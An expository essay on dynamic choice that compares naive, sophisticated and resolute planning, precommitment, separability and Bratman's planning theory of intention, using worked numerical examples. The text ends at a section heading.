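# Resolute Choice and Plan Commitment as Alternatives to Predicting One's Own Deviations

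## Why would a planner need to predict its own later choices?

In resolute choice, an agent picks the plan that looks best and then carries it out, even at points where it would now choose differently if it set the plan aside. The idea belongs to the theory of dynamic choice, in which philosophers and economists study decisions spread over time. The philosopher Edward McClennen gave the best-known defence of it, and Michael Bratman's planning theory of intention supports keeping to plans in a different form. Both respond to the problem that the value of an act today often depends on what the agent does tomorrow, when it may want something else. The usual advice is to forecast one's own later choices and plan around them.

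### Trees, plans and the ropes of Ulysses

Decision theorists draw such problems as trees with choice points, where the agent selects a branch, and chance points, where events outside the agent's control determine the branch. Every path from the root ends in an outcome. A plan specifies what the agent will do at some or all of the choice points it may later face.

The stock example is Homer's story of Ulysses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents as a tree with two choice points. Before he reaches the island of the Sirens, Ulysses can have his crew tie him to the mast, which gets him home with some humiliation, or he can sail unrestrained. If he sails unrestrained, he will hear the song and then either continue home or stay on the island for good. Before setting sail, he ranks the free passage home first, the ropes second and the island last. But he expects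 the song to change his mind, so he chooses the ropes. This is precommitment, in which a planner uses an external restraint to make a later deviation impossible.

He reaches that conclusion by backward induction, which solves a decision tree from its last choices to its first. The agent starts at a final choice point, works out what it would choose there, rules out the other branches and moves back one step. Ulysses on the open sea would stay with the Sirens, so he rules out the branch that leads home from there. In harbour, he is left to choose between the ropes and the island. Each earlier choice therefore rests on a prediction of what the agent would do later.

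The method can only use choice points that the tree contains. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) retells the story to illustrate this limit. Earlier sailors had a tree that included a short route past the island and a long one around it, but not the fatal choice. Odysseus had a better tree because the sorceress Circe described it to him, and his self-knowledge came largely from what she told him about the song's effect on sailors.

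Backward induction is only a convenience for some agents. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, considers agents that maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the values of the outcomes, and update their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Expected utility can be written as a sum with one part for each branch, so a plan that is best at the start remains best at every later point. Such an agent also satisfies separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what can still be reached from it. It can predict its later choices, but doing so will never give it a reason to abandon the plan it wanted.

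### A plan that looks different on the day

In the following example, the choice an agent plans now differs from the one it will make later. The agent gives every future reward half the weight of a present one, however distant. At time 0, it can either lock in a reward of 8 that arrives at time 2 or start a project. If it starts the project, at time 1 it can either abandon it for an immediate reward of 6 or continue and receive 10 at time 2.

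| Outcome | Reward | Worth at time 0 | Worth at time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, then continue | 10 at time 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Lock in | 8 at time 2 | 4 | no longer on offer |
| Start, then abandon | 6 at time 1 | 3 | 6 |

At time 0, both ways of finishing the project lie in the future, so the agent discounts both rewards by half and prefers the larger one. At time 1, the reward of 6 is immediate and counts in full, while the reward of 10 still counts as 5. The agent's preference between abandoning and continuing has reversed, even though it has learned nothing new.

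Economists call this pattern of weights quasi-hyperbolic discounting. In the standard form, the agent at date t values a stream of rewards u as

u(t) + β[δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + …]

where δ sets the ordinary long-run discount and β, a number below 1, marks down everything that is not immediate. The example has β = 1/2 and δ = 1.

The economist Strotz (1955) gave the classic analysis of when such reversals occur in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He considered a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and weights each date by its distance from the present. He proved that the consumer will reaffirm the original plan at every later date only if the weight shrinks by a constant proportion with each unit of delay, so that the weight at delay t is kᵗ for some constant k. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

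The example's weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/2 break this rule. If they are 1, 1/2 and 1/4 instead, the reversal disappears. At time 0, abandoning is worth 3, continuing 2.5 and locking in 2, and at time 1 abandoning still beats continuing, by 6 to 5. This second agent is more impatient than the first, but it can plan without predicting whether it will follow its plan, because it will still prefer that plan at time 1.

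### Where reversals come from

Present bias, the extra pull of whatever is immediate, is the most familiar source of deviations from a plan. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) quotes the psychologist George Ainslie's report that most adults would rather have $50 now than $100 in two years, while almost nobody prefers $50 in four years to $100 in six. After four years the second choice becomes the same as the first, so most people who had planned to wait for the $100 would then take the $50.

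Attitudes to risk or ambiguity can have the same effect when they depart from expected utility. In Jaffray's example, an agent that dislikes betting on unknown odds faces an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. One bet wins on black if a fair coin lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Its chance of winning is exactly one third whatever the mixture, so before the toss the agent likes it as much as a bet on red, and prefers it if a small bonus is added. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent is left with a bet on black at unknown odds and would rather switch to red.

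An agent can also leave its plan while its preferences stay fixed, if those preferences are intransitive or incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives a case of each. Warren Quinn's "self-torturer" wears a device with 1,001 settings and earns $10,000 for every irreversible step up. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers one more step, yet he prefers the lowest setting to the agony of the highest. John Broome's Abraham cannot rank obeying God above or below saving his son's life. He may reasonably set out for the mountain and then reasonably turn back at its foot. Turning back there is definitely worse than never having left, because the journey has already damaged his son's trust.

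### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Strotz described how people respond to reversals, beginning with those who do not foresee them. His "spendthrift", whom later writers call naive, picks the plan that looks best now and chooses again at every later point. In the example, the naive agent compares 5, 4 and 3, starts the project and intends to finish it. At time 1 it compares 6 with 5 and abandons the project, which is the outcome it ranked last at the outset.

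The naive agent predicts its own behaviour, but incorrectly. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) show this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* by writing such agents as short computer programs. To value an act, the program has to call a model of the agent's next choice, since later rewards depend on it. The naive version evaluates that later choice with the discounts that apply now. The sophisticated version resets the delay to zero, and so uses the weights that will apply when the choice is made. The two programs are otherwise the same. Their naive agent, Alice, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, which passes a donut shop, and ends up eating donuts. Beth, who has similar preferences but an accurate model of herself, walks the long way round.

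Sophisticated choice means predicting one's later choices and picking the best of the plans one predicts one will follow. Strotz called it consistent planning. In the example, the sophisticated agent predicts that it would abandon the project at time 1, which makes starting it worth only 3 at time 0, so it takes the locked 8, which is worth 4. In *Who Are I*, a survey of the mathematics, He and Zhou (2021) treat the agent at different dates as different players in a game. A sophisticated plan is an equilibrium of that game, meaning that at every date and in every state, the planned act is the best one available if all later selves keep to the plan.

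An agent that predicts its later choices accurately is still biased toward the present. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* that the sophisticated agent favours its present self as much as the naive one does, and differs only in being realistic about what its later selves will do. The sophisticated agent can even end up with less than the naive one. He and Zhou cite a result of this kind by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, and the half-weight agent can reproduce it. Suppose the agent may collect a single reward once: 4 at time 0, 7 at time 1 or 12 at time 2. At time 1 it would take the 7, because the 12 would then count as only 6. The sophisticated agent foresees this, values waiting at 3.5 and takes the 4. The naive agent waits because it expects to hold out for the 12, but takes the 7 at time 1 and so ends up with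 3 more than the sophisticated agent.

A less severe version of the same complaint applies to the project example. The sophisticated agent gets 8 when it could have had 10, and at every date it would rank the 10 above the 8. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, describes a person who wants to watch one television episode in her coffee break, knows that after one she will want a second, and so watches none. At each moment she prefers one episode to none. Thoma reads her abstinence as a precommitment that sacrifices the first episode to avoid the second, a sacrifice she would not need to make if she were able to stop after one. The loss is clearer in Jaffray's urn, where an agent that foresees its switch to red settles for a bet that pays slightly less, whatever happens, than the plan it gave up.

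The agent could recover the 10 with a better precommitment device, such as an arrangement at time 0 to forfeit 2 if it abandons the project. At time 1, abandoning is then worth 4 and continuing is worth 5, so it continues. At time 0 it would give up almost a full unit of present reward for this arrangement, the difference between 5 and 4. Strotz thought precommitment of this sort was everywhere, and listed insurance policies, Christmas savings clubs and his own decision to draw his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He explained that people do not precommit more because tastes and opportunities are uncertain, and people will pay to keep their options open as well as to close them.

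The resolute agent has no such device. It picks the best plan, starts the project, and notices at time 1 that abandoning would be worth 6 and continuing 5. It continues because that was the plan, and receives 10. A penalty or a rope changes the decision tree, while resolve leaves it unchanged, so the agent could still abandon the project. Economists' labels can blur this distinction. He and Zhou's "precommitter" solves the problem once at time 0 and sticks to the answer, which also yields 10, but the definition leaves open what holds her to it.

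At time 0, the resolute and naive agents look the same, since both start the project and intend to finish it. They act differently at time 1. The naive agent had relied on a forecast that its preferences would not change, while the resolute agent relies on the plan and can admit from the start that its preferences will change.

Whether an agent may rationally do this is disputed. Strotz dismissed the idea in passing, arguing that it is not rational to obey an old plan merely because it was once best if another plan is best now. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory doubts that choosing against one's all-things-considered preferences makes sense, and adds that resolute choice was never meant for a case like that of Ulysses, whose attitudes the song changes. But the resolute agent ends up with 10, while an agent who is rational by the critics' standard ends up with 8.

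The other question is what such an agent has to know about itself. An agent's self-model is whatever it represents about its own abilities, dispositions, future choices and future changes. Self-prediction is the part that forecasts its later choices. The sophisticated agent cannot act at time 0 without self-prediction, while the resolute agent seems to need only the plan. But if the resolute agent's resolve fails at time 1, it ends with 6, less than the 8 it turned down, so starting the project is a good idea only if the agent will follow through. Does relying on a plan remove the need for a self-model, or does it still involve predicting that the agent will follow through?

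## What is resolute choice, and what is the case for it?

McClennen developed resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). In *Connections* (1990), a late chapter of that book, he describes the narrow aim of showing that an agent whose attitudes to risk do not fit expected utility can still carry out its plans, and can justify doing so by the results. Later, in *Rethinking rational cooperation*, he claimed more broadly that rational agents can coordinate with their own future selves by letting the plans they have deliberately adopted guide them. Whether such agents still have to predict their own behavior depends on what their resolve consists of, which McClennen's definitions do not settle.

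### Which condition each chooser gives up

Lotito works through McClennen's reasoning with a small decision tree in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. The agent prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. This pattern, called the common ratio effect, violates expected utility theory.

At the start, the agent can enter a lottery or take a side deal. The lottery has a 66% chance of ending at once with nothing. Otherwise the agent reaches a second choice point, where it picks between a certain $2,400 and a gamble with a 33/34 chance of $2,500. At the start, then, a plan to gamble gives a 33% chance of $2,500 (34/100 times 33/34), and a plan to take the certain money gives a 34% chance of $2,400. The side deal gives a 34% chance of $2,401 and pays $1 otherwise, so it is always one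 dollar better than the plan to take the certain money. The extra dollar is too little to make the agent prefer the side deal to the plan to gamble, so at the start it ranks the plan to gamble first, the side deal second and the plan to take the certain money last.

| Chooser | At the start | At the second choice point | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Enters, intending to gamble | Takes the $2,400 | Dynamic consistency |
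| Sophisticated | Takes the side deal | Never arrives | Agreement between whole-plan and step-by-step choice |
| Resolute | Enters, intending to gamble | Gambles | Separability |

McClennen defines the first and last of these conditions by comparing several ways of judging what the agent can still do at a later choice point n:

- what remains, from n onward, of the plans the agent found acceptable at the outset;
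- the courses of action from n onward that it finds acceptable once it stands at n;
- the courses of action it would find acceptable if the tree began at n, with no history and no branches left behind.

Dynamic consistency requires the first set to match the second at any point that an acceptable plan can reach. Separability requires the second set to match the third. The remaining condition, which McClennen calls normal-form/extensive-form coincidence, requires the agent to find the same plans acceptable in two whole trees, one where it chooses step by step and one where it picks an entire plan in a single opening move and a mechanism carries the plan out.

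The naive and sophisticated agents both treat the second choice point as a fresh start. The naive agent therefore drops the plan it adopted, while the sophisticated agent avoids inconsistency by refusing to adopt a plan it would drop. But the sophisticated agent would have picked the gamble if a machine could have carried out the plan, so its choice depends on whether it has to choose in steps. The resolute agent gambles with or without the machine. To do this, it has to judge the gamble at the second choice point differently from how it would judge the same gamble offered with no earlier plan.

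### From the conditions to expected utility

The three conditions cannot all hold for this agent, by an argument that applies to any lotteries A, B and Q. Suppose that in a decision tree, chance leads with probability p to a choice between A and B, and otherwise to Q. Suppose also that the agent prefers "B with probability p, otherwise Q" to "A with probability p, otherwise Q". If it could choose a whole plan at once, it would plan to take B. By the coincidence condition, it adopts the same plan when it has to choose step by step. Dynamic consistency then makes B the acceptable choice when the agent reaches the choice between A and B, and separability makes B the acceptable choice if the agent faces those options afresh. So the agent must prefer B to A outright.

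This is the independence axiom, which says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never changes their order. It is the part of expected utility theory that the common ratio effect violates. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, had started from the principle that an agent should value acts only by their consequences, so the shape of the decision tree leading to those consequences should make no difference. From this principle and a consistency requirement, Hammond derived both independence and a complete, transitive ranking of options, which give expected utility when combined with some technical assumptions. McClennen split Hammond's principle into the separate conditions above, so that a critic could accept some and reject others.

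McClennen rejected separability, as did Machina in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). Machina calls separability "consequentialism", but Hammond uses that word for a broader principle. Machina's example uses the preferences that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

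An earlier version by Howard Raiffa, which Lotito retells, turns these preferences into a problem about plans. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If a white ball comes out, the agent chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. If an orange ball comes out, the agent gets a prize fixed in advance. The agent plans to take the certain $1 million on white if the orange prize is $1 million, but to gamble if the orange prize is nothing. Once a white ball is out, the agent has the same options in both cases. If it treats them as fresh choices, it will choose the same way in both and so abandon its plan in one of them.

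Machina replied that the agent need not treat them as fresh choices. He described a risk that the agent ran but that did not come about as "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but still relevant. At the later point, the agent still applies its preference function to the whole original lottery, including the 89% chance that can no longer occur, so it makes the same comparison as at the outset and gets the same answer.

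*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) finds this way of counting past risks implausible, but it also finds a fault in Hammond's argument. If an agent's goals come from its preferences among the gambles now open to it, then choosing the best available gamble at each step makes sense, and the agent has no reason to match what it would have chosen at the start. If its goals come from its preferences among the gambles that were open at the start, the reverse holds. Hammond's argument needs both demands, but neither account of the agent's goals supports both. On this reading, an agent with Allais preferences who switches on the white ball has only put one of its preferences above another. To show that this is a mistake, a critic would have to show that, whatever happens, the agent loses something it wants.

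### The urn, with numbers

Jaffray's urn, in which the mix of black and yellow balls is unknown, gives an example of such a loss. Before a coin is tossed, the agent can commit to a bet on black if the coin lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. This bet pays 100 if it wins, plus a bonus of 1 whether or not it wins. Alternatively, the agent can wait for the toss and then choose a bet that pays 100 if it wins. After heads, it would choose between red with no bonus and black with a bonus of 2. After tails, it would choose between red with no bonus and yellow with a bonus of 2.

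Jaffray scores bets with a rule called Choquet expected utility, which here adds 100 times the winning event's weight to the guaranteed amount. Red and the fixed bet each win with a known chance of one third, so each gets a weight of 1/3. Black alone and yellow alone have unknown chances and get less weight, say 1/4 each.

After heads, red is worth 33.3 and black is worth 2 + 25 = 27, so the agent would take red. After tails, it would prefer red to yellow for the same reason. A sophisticated agent foresees both choices and values waiting at 33.3, so it takes the fixed bet, which is worth 34.3. A resolute agent waits, then bets on black after heads and on yellow after tails. At the start, that plan is worth 35.3. Its payoffs compare with those of the fixed bet as follows.

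| | Heads, red | Heads, black | Heads, yellow | Tails, red | Tails, black | Tails, yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bet | 1 | 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Wait, then black or yellow | 2 | 102 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 102 |

The resolute plan pays 1 more in every column, so the sophisticated agent ends up with less money however the coin and the ball turn out, even though it wants money at every point. In the $2,400 example, the resolute agent only got the gamble it had preferred at the start, and someone could ask why that early preference should count for more than the later one.

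A small change to the tree shows the drawback of this. Suppose that after tails the bonus attaches to black again instead of yellow, and that the fixed bet now pays nothing. Betting on black both times would leave the odds unknown, so the best plan at the start is now to bet on red both times. The choice after heads is unchanged, but the resolute agent now bets on red there instead of black. To know what to do after heads, it has to remember what it planned to do after tails.

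Some agents that dislike unknown odds avoid this conflict in some trees. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) worked out when agents that follow one standard model of ambiguity aversion can satisfy both dynamic consistency and separability, and found that the range of situations is narrower than one might expect.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld denies that the loss shows any fault in the sophisticated agent. He argues that the better plan was never available to the agent, because the agent would not have carried it out. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* responds with a variant in which Frieda, an agent with Allais preferences, foresees that she will switch to the certain million and pays a small fee to lock in the gamble. The plan to gamble without paying was unavailable to her only because she always chooses whatever she prefers at the time. That habit is in dispute,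 so Seidenfeld cannot use it to settle which plans she could have followed.

The same source explains why Frieda could gamble without paying and still be rational. A Cookie Monster that cares only about how many cookies it eats can give up 40 cookies for an even chance of 100, or refuse, and its love of cookies does not settle which is right. If goals concern only outcomes, attitudes to risk are a matter of style within wide limits, and Frieda does nothing wrong when she overrides hers to save the fee. This defence does not extend to temptation, because an agent that resists an immediate reward has to act against its present preference between the outcomes themselves, which looks like a failure to pursue its own goals. The case for resolve is therefore stronger for agents with unusual attitudes to risk than for agents tempted by immediate rewards.

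### Cooperation between earlier and later selves

McClennen's positive argument starts from a standard he takes from David Hume. According to Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction*, the standard is that a way of choosing is rational if it leads the agent to means sufficient for its ends. A condition is a requirement of rationality only if an agent that breaks it pursues its ends less effectively than it could have. Resolute agents break separability, so the question is whether doing so ever makes them less effective at pursuing their ends.

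Judged from the start, a resolute agent who follows through does at least as well as a sophisticated agent. The sophisticated agent picks only from the plans it predicts it will follow, while the resolute agent picks from all the plans in the tree, including those. McClennen concludes that rationality does not require separability, though the philosopher Johan Gustafsson has since defended the requirement.

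The qualification "judged from the start" matters because the later self has to carry out the plan. McClennen treats an agent's successive selves as parties to a joint undertaking. In his view, sophisticated choice presupposes that these selves are as separate as strangers, each doing what suits it and expecting the others to do the same, while resolute choice presupposes an arrangement among them. He thinks agents can plausibly choose resolutely when the plan satisfies what he calls intrapersonal optimality, meaning that the earlier and later selves both do better with the plan than without it.

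The project example from the previous section meets this test. At time 0 the agent prefers finishing the project to the locked reward. At time 1 finishing is worth 5, while the locked reward of 8 would be worth 4 after discounting. So the later self also does better under the plan than if the agent had locked in, even though it passes up the 6. The 6 is available only because the earlier self trusted the later one to finish.

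Lotito gives a longer case, which can be read as a single agent whose preferences change back and forth. At each of three points the agent can stop or go on. Stopping at the first gives outcome d, at the second c and at the third b, and going on throughout gives a. At the first and third points the agent ranks the outcomes b, a, d, c, and at the second it ranks them a, d, c, b. By backward induction, the third self would stop for b, so the second would stop for c, and the first therefore stops for d. Yet all three prefer a to d, and they can have a if the third self gives up b. In some other trees, Lotito found two outcomes that every self prefers to the one backward induction gives, and mutual benefit does not determine which of the two the selves should aim for. She suggests that the theory would need an account of bargaining.

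But the last self may not keep its side of the arrangement. Jaffray calls this the fundamental problem with resolute choice, since game theory already offers sophisticated choice as the credible solution for players who cannot bind each other. He replies that successive selves share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. Both points make an agreement easier to reach, but they don't give the third self in Lotito's example any further reward for passing up b, because by then the earlier selves have already done what it needed from them.

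Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, notes that McClennen claims superiority for resolute choice only where the earlier and later selves can agree on what is best. His claim therefore doesn't cover conversions and addictions in which the later self rejects the plan's goal outright.

### Judging procedures instead of acts

The philosopher David Gauthier defended resolve differently, and McClennen came to share his view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to work by Gauthier in 1994 and by McClennen in 1990 and 1997. On their view, an agent is rational when it deliberates by the procedure that best serves its concerns, and an act is rational when that procedure recommends it. The best procedure does not always pick the best act. In a situation like the toxin puzzle, an agent gains by intending an act that it will later have no reason to perform. An agent that always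 picks the best act cannot form such an intention, so it gains less than one that sticks to a plan it did well to adopt.

Gauthier had already applied this kind of reasoning to dealings between people. As McClennen explains in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* holds that it can be rational to be disposed to keep to a fair cooperative scheme, even where another act would bring more utility. McClennen later drew the parallel himself in *Rethinking rational cooperation*. Orthodox rational agents can cooperate only if someone enforces the terms. Enforcement uses up resources, just as Frieda's fee does in the single-person case, so they get a second-best result.

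In both the pragmatic argument and Gauthier's version, success is the test of whether a procedure is rational. Verbeek calls this doctrine pragmatic foundationalism and doubts both of its claims, that a rational procedure must succeed and that a successful procedure must be rational. He starts with David Velleman's objection that the argument is circular, because choosing a procedure for its success is itself a practical choice that needs a procedure to govern it. Verbeek does not think this objection settles the matter, since a convinced pragmatist will answer that only success could count in a procedure's favour.

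Verbeek puts more weight on a comparison with belief. Careful reasoning can lead to a false belief and careless reasoning to a true one, so truth is neither necessary nor sufficient for a belief to be rational. He thinks the same is true of success and rational action. Gauthier had denied the parallel. He argued that a person in Stalin's Russia might see that her life would go better if she believed whatever the party claimed, against the evidence. But she could never see, at the moment of acting, that an act would make her life go better and yet that procedures aimed at success counted against it. Verbeek replies that this compares the wrong things, since beliefs aim at truth and not at a good life. The parallel holds once this is corrected, because no one can recognise a belief as true while thinking that sound methods of inquiry count against it. On his account, a rational planner needs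 a justified belief that its procedure will succeed.

Verbeek then describes three agents whose preferences shift in the same pattern, and argues that they should follow different procedures. The first wants to minimize its greatest possible regret. It can take bet B now, or give it up and choose later between A and C. In three equally unknown states of the world, A pays $5, $2 or $10, B pays $10, $5 or $1, and C pays nothing, $10 or $4. With all three bets available, the largest possible regret is 8 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C, so the agent prefers A. Once B is gone, the largest possible regret is 8 for A and 6 for C, so it prefers C. Verbeek thinks this agent should stick to A, because regret concerns everything one could have had, including what one has already turned down. The second agent might try an addictive drug and would need more willpower to stop than it is likely to have. Verbeek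 thinks it should be sophisticated and abstain. The third, a boy named Mark, finds girls repellent, foresees that he will soon think otherwise, and wonders whether to enrol in an all-male military school. Verbeek thinks he should do nothing and let his preferences change.

The last two cases do little to weaken McClennen's pragmatic argument. That argument depends on the ability to follow through, which the addict lacks, and Mark's earlier and later selves do not agree on what is best. Verbeek also argues that where preferences are intransitive or incomplete, there may be no best outcome for a procedure to reach. This is a fair point about his first agent, but it does not apply to Jaffray's urn, where one plan pays more than the other whatever happens and the agent always prefers more money.

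His general doubt about success weakens arguments on both sides. Economists and philosophers often defend expected utility by showing that agents who violate it end up worse off by their own standards. *Pragmatic Arguments for Rationality Constraints* (2008) concludes that such arguments fail to show that the constraints they support are rational in themselves. If success is not a test of rationality, McClennen loses his best argument for resolve, and his opponents lose one of their best arguments for separability.

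### What "resolute" can mean

Writers use "resolute" for at least three different abilities. One is an inner power to bind oneself, which lets the agent carry out its plan even if it would rather do something else at the later choice point. Lotito describes McClennen's agent this way, saying that it acts on its resolve where the plan requires a choice it "disprefers".

Read strictly, McClennen's formal conditions suggest instead that the resolute agent does not act against its judgement and needs no willpower. The agent satisfies dynamic consistency, so when it reaches the later choice point, it finds the planned act acceptable. It would reject that act only if it faced the same options in a new decision tree, without the history. Its preferences depend on the path it has taken, as those of Machina's agent do. Lotito treats McClennen's and Machina's models as substantially the same.

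Path-sensitive preferences and a power to keep to plans can affect choice differently outside the standard trees. If an agent reaches the white ball without having made any plan, its path-sensitive preferences can still guide its choice, since they depend on the risks it has run, but a power to keep to plans cannot, because there is no plan to keep to. If two plans were equally good at the start and the agent adopted one of them, the power to bind itself would lead it to follow that plan, while preferences over the risks run so far would leave it indifferent. The difference is clearest in cases of temptation. The agent with the half-finished project has run no risks that could change its view of the 6, so only an inner power, or a preference for keeping to plans as such, will get it to the 10.

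In a third sense, resolute choice is a compromise between an agent's selves at different times. Jaffray points out that obeying the first self is only a special case of cooperation, and that later selves might agree only to rule out certain acts, or to follow earlier recommendations up to a limit. In Lotito's example with three choice points, the first self likes outcome b best but settles for a. An agent that binds itself to whatever looks best at the start would aim for b, the worst outcome for the middle self.

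These abilities also differ in what they require the agent to know about itself. An agent with path-sensitive preferences needs a record of the risks it has run, and it can forecast its later choices from its current ranking because that ranking will not change. An agent that relies on willpower must judge whether its willpower will last. An agent that seeks a compromise must know what its later selves will want before it can find a plan that benefits them all. A sophisticated chooser uses the same knowledge.

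## How do plans guide an agent in Bratman's theory?

McClennen asked whether an agent can keep to a plan when doing so means giving something up. Michael Bratman began, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), with the more ordinary question of why anyone decides today what to do on Sunday instead of waiting until then.

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons for making plans. Deliberation takes time and attention, which are often short at the moment of action, so it helps to do some of it earlier. People also have to coordinate with others and with themselves at other times, which they can't do if they leave everything open. Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, adds that coordination depends on people being able to predict their own actions, even though they poorly understand the mechanisms behind their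 behaviour. Plans make these predictions easier. A woman who plans to fly home on Sunday can tell her husband to expect her without working out how she will feel that day, because she needs to know little more about herself than that she usually does what she has planned.

A plan can support such a forecast only if it is more than a record of the agent's current preferences. Bratman treats intentions as states distinct from desires and beliefs, and describes them by their role in an agent's thinking. The philosopher Donald Davidson came close to treating them as records of current preferences when he compared an intention to "an interim report", a judgement that the agent has no reason to act on if its view of the situation turns out to be wrong.

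### The flight home

Bratman's example is his own plan to fly back to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. The plan is partial because it fixes the flight but not when he will leave the hotel or how he will get to the airport. Unlike an agent facing a decision tree, a traveller has no list of every option in advance and fills in the plan as the weekend goes on.

In Bratman's theory, an agent's plans must be consistent, meaning that he could carry them all out together if his beliefs are true. They must also be means-end coherent, meaning that he settles on the necessary means and preliminary steps in time. If he has to leave for the airport now and still hasn't decided how to get there, his plan lacks means-end coherence.

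An agent who plans to go to the airport must work out how to get there, because his plans must be means-end coherent. They must also be consistent, which rules out some options before he weighs them. An afternoon limousine would get him to the airport, but he plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he does not consider it. Bratman calls this constraint a "filter of admissibility". A cab and a bus after the meeting both pass the filter, and he compares them by speed, convenience and cost.

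How good an option is doesn't affect whether it passes the filter. Even if the limousine were free, it would be excluded, and Bratman would have to reconsider meeting his friend to find out whether the limousine was worth taking. This saves effort, but a planner will sometimes miss a better option.

His intention to fly does not count as an extra reason for flying. If it did, people could make any act more reasonable just by deciding on it, a problem Bratman calls bootstrapping. Bratman says that intentions instead supply "framework reasons", which determine the questions and options that come up in deliberation. Their force depends on how well planning as a whole serves the agent's desires.

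Intentions can support further planning only if they normally control conduct and stay in place. If Bratman plans to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he tries to take one. If he kept asking himself all weekend whether to fly on Sunday, he could not arrange anything else around the flight. An agent therefore leaves the question closed by default, and Bratman regards this resistance to reconsideration as part of what it is to have an intention.

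### When beliefs change

Suppose a woman has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. If she learns that the play has sold out, she has to reconsider, because she cannot rationally intend to do what she believes she can't. If she hears that the play is even better than she thought, she has no need to reconsider. Bratman is more interested in cases between these two, such as when she arrives to find that the tickets cost more than she expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby. She then has some reason to reconsider, but is not required to.

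Bratman sorts these situations by what would happen if she reconsidered. The numbers below are illustrative and assume that she loses 2 units of whatever she values by reconsidering.

| Case | What she would conclude | Gain from switching | Gain minus cost of reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering would not change the plan | The play is still best | 0 | −2 |
| It would change the plan but is not worth it | The quartet is slightly better | 1 | −1 |
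| It would change the plan and is worth it | The quartet is much better | 5 | 3 |

Reconsidering would take time. She has probably also fitted other plans around the play, such as dinner at a restaurant next door, and would have to check each alternative against those plans.

In the middle case, she can reasonably see the play, even though she would reasonably have picked the quartet if she had started from scratch. Her earlier decision matters, although it doesn't make the play any better. McClennen rejects separability, but this much is compatible with it, because the effort of thinking again still lies ahead of her.

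An agent cannot easily tell whether a plan is worth reconsidering without doing some of the thinking she is trying to avoid. Bratman points out that people who regularly deliberated about whether to reconsider would get stuck deliberating. Instead, people rely on habits that lead them to reconsider in response to some kinds of news but not others.

### Good habits and rule-worship

Bratman judges these habits by their long-run effects. A habit is reasonable if its expected contribution to satisfying the agent's rational desires passes some threshold, even if it is not the best possible habit. It is reasonable for the woman to carry out her plan if she had good reason to form it and a reasonable habit kept her from reconsidering it. Bratman calls this a two-tier account because consequences justify the habit, and the habit justifies her not reconsidering on a particular evening.

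If the only aim were to save deliberation, the ideal habit would be to reconsider a plan only when doing so was worth the time and effort. But a habit also affects how well the agent can coordinate. If a friend knows that she rarely drops a lunch appointment, he will go to more trouble to make one with her. Someone starting a book has to make sacrifices that are worthwhile only if she will still be writing it in a year, and she can justify them more easily if she knows that she doesn't treat every difficulty as an excuse to reconsider.

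This structure resembles rule utilitarianism, which judges rules by their consequences and acts by whether they fit the rules. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected to that theory with cases like a promise made to a dying person on a desert island. Suppose keeping promises generally has good consequences, but breaking this one would do more good. Someone who accepted the rule only for its consequences would seem to have no reason to follow it here, and Smart called following it anyway "superstitious rule-worship". Bratman faces the same objection if the theatregoer can see that she would do much better by switching, but stays with the play because her habit is a good one on the whole.

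One reply is that any good habit would include an exception for obvious cases. Bratman thinks this is usually true, but he cannot guarantee it, since an agent might sometimes do better in the long run without the exception. He therefore restricts the theory so that an agent must reconsider, however useful its habit, when it is obvious to the agent that reconsidering is worth the effort and it has no special reason to distrust its own judgement.

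McClennen argued in 1990 that Bratman's reasoning supports a stronger conclusion. If an agent benefits from coordinating with its later self, it can gain from a policy of keeping to its plan even when dropping the plan looks plainly better at the time. Bratman agrees that the benefits of coordination count in favour of a policy, but replies that McClennen's conclusion depends on removing the restriction. Without the restriction, a reflective agent would have to believe both that consequences justify its habit and that it should now ignore an overwhelming argument from consequences. Bratman conjectured that an artificial planner might not need the restriction, because its designer can choose its habits from outside.

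The clause about distrusting one's own judgement matters most in cases of temptation. Someone at a bar may find it obvious that another drink is the best option, yet she has good reason to doubt a judgement she makes there.

### Temptation and the no-regret condition

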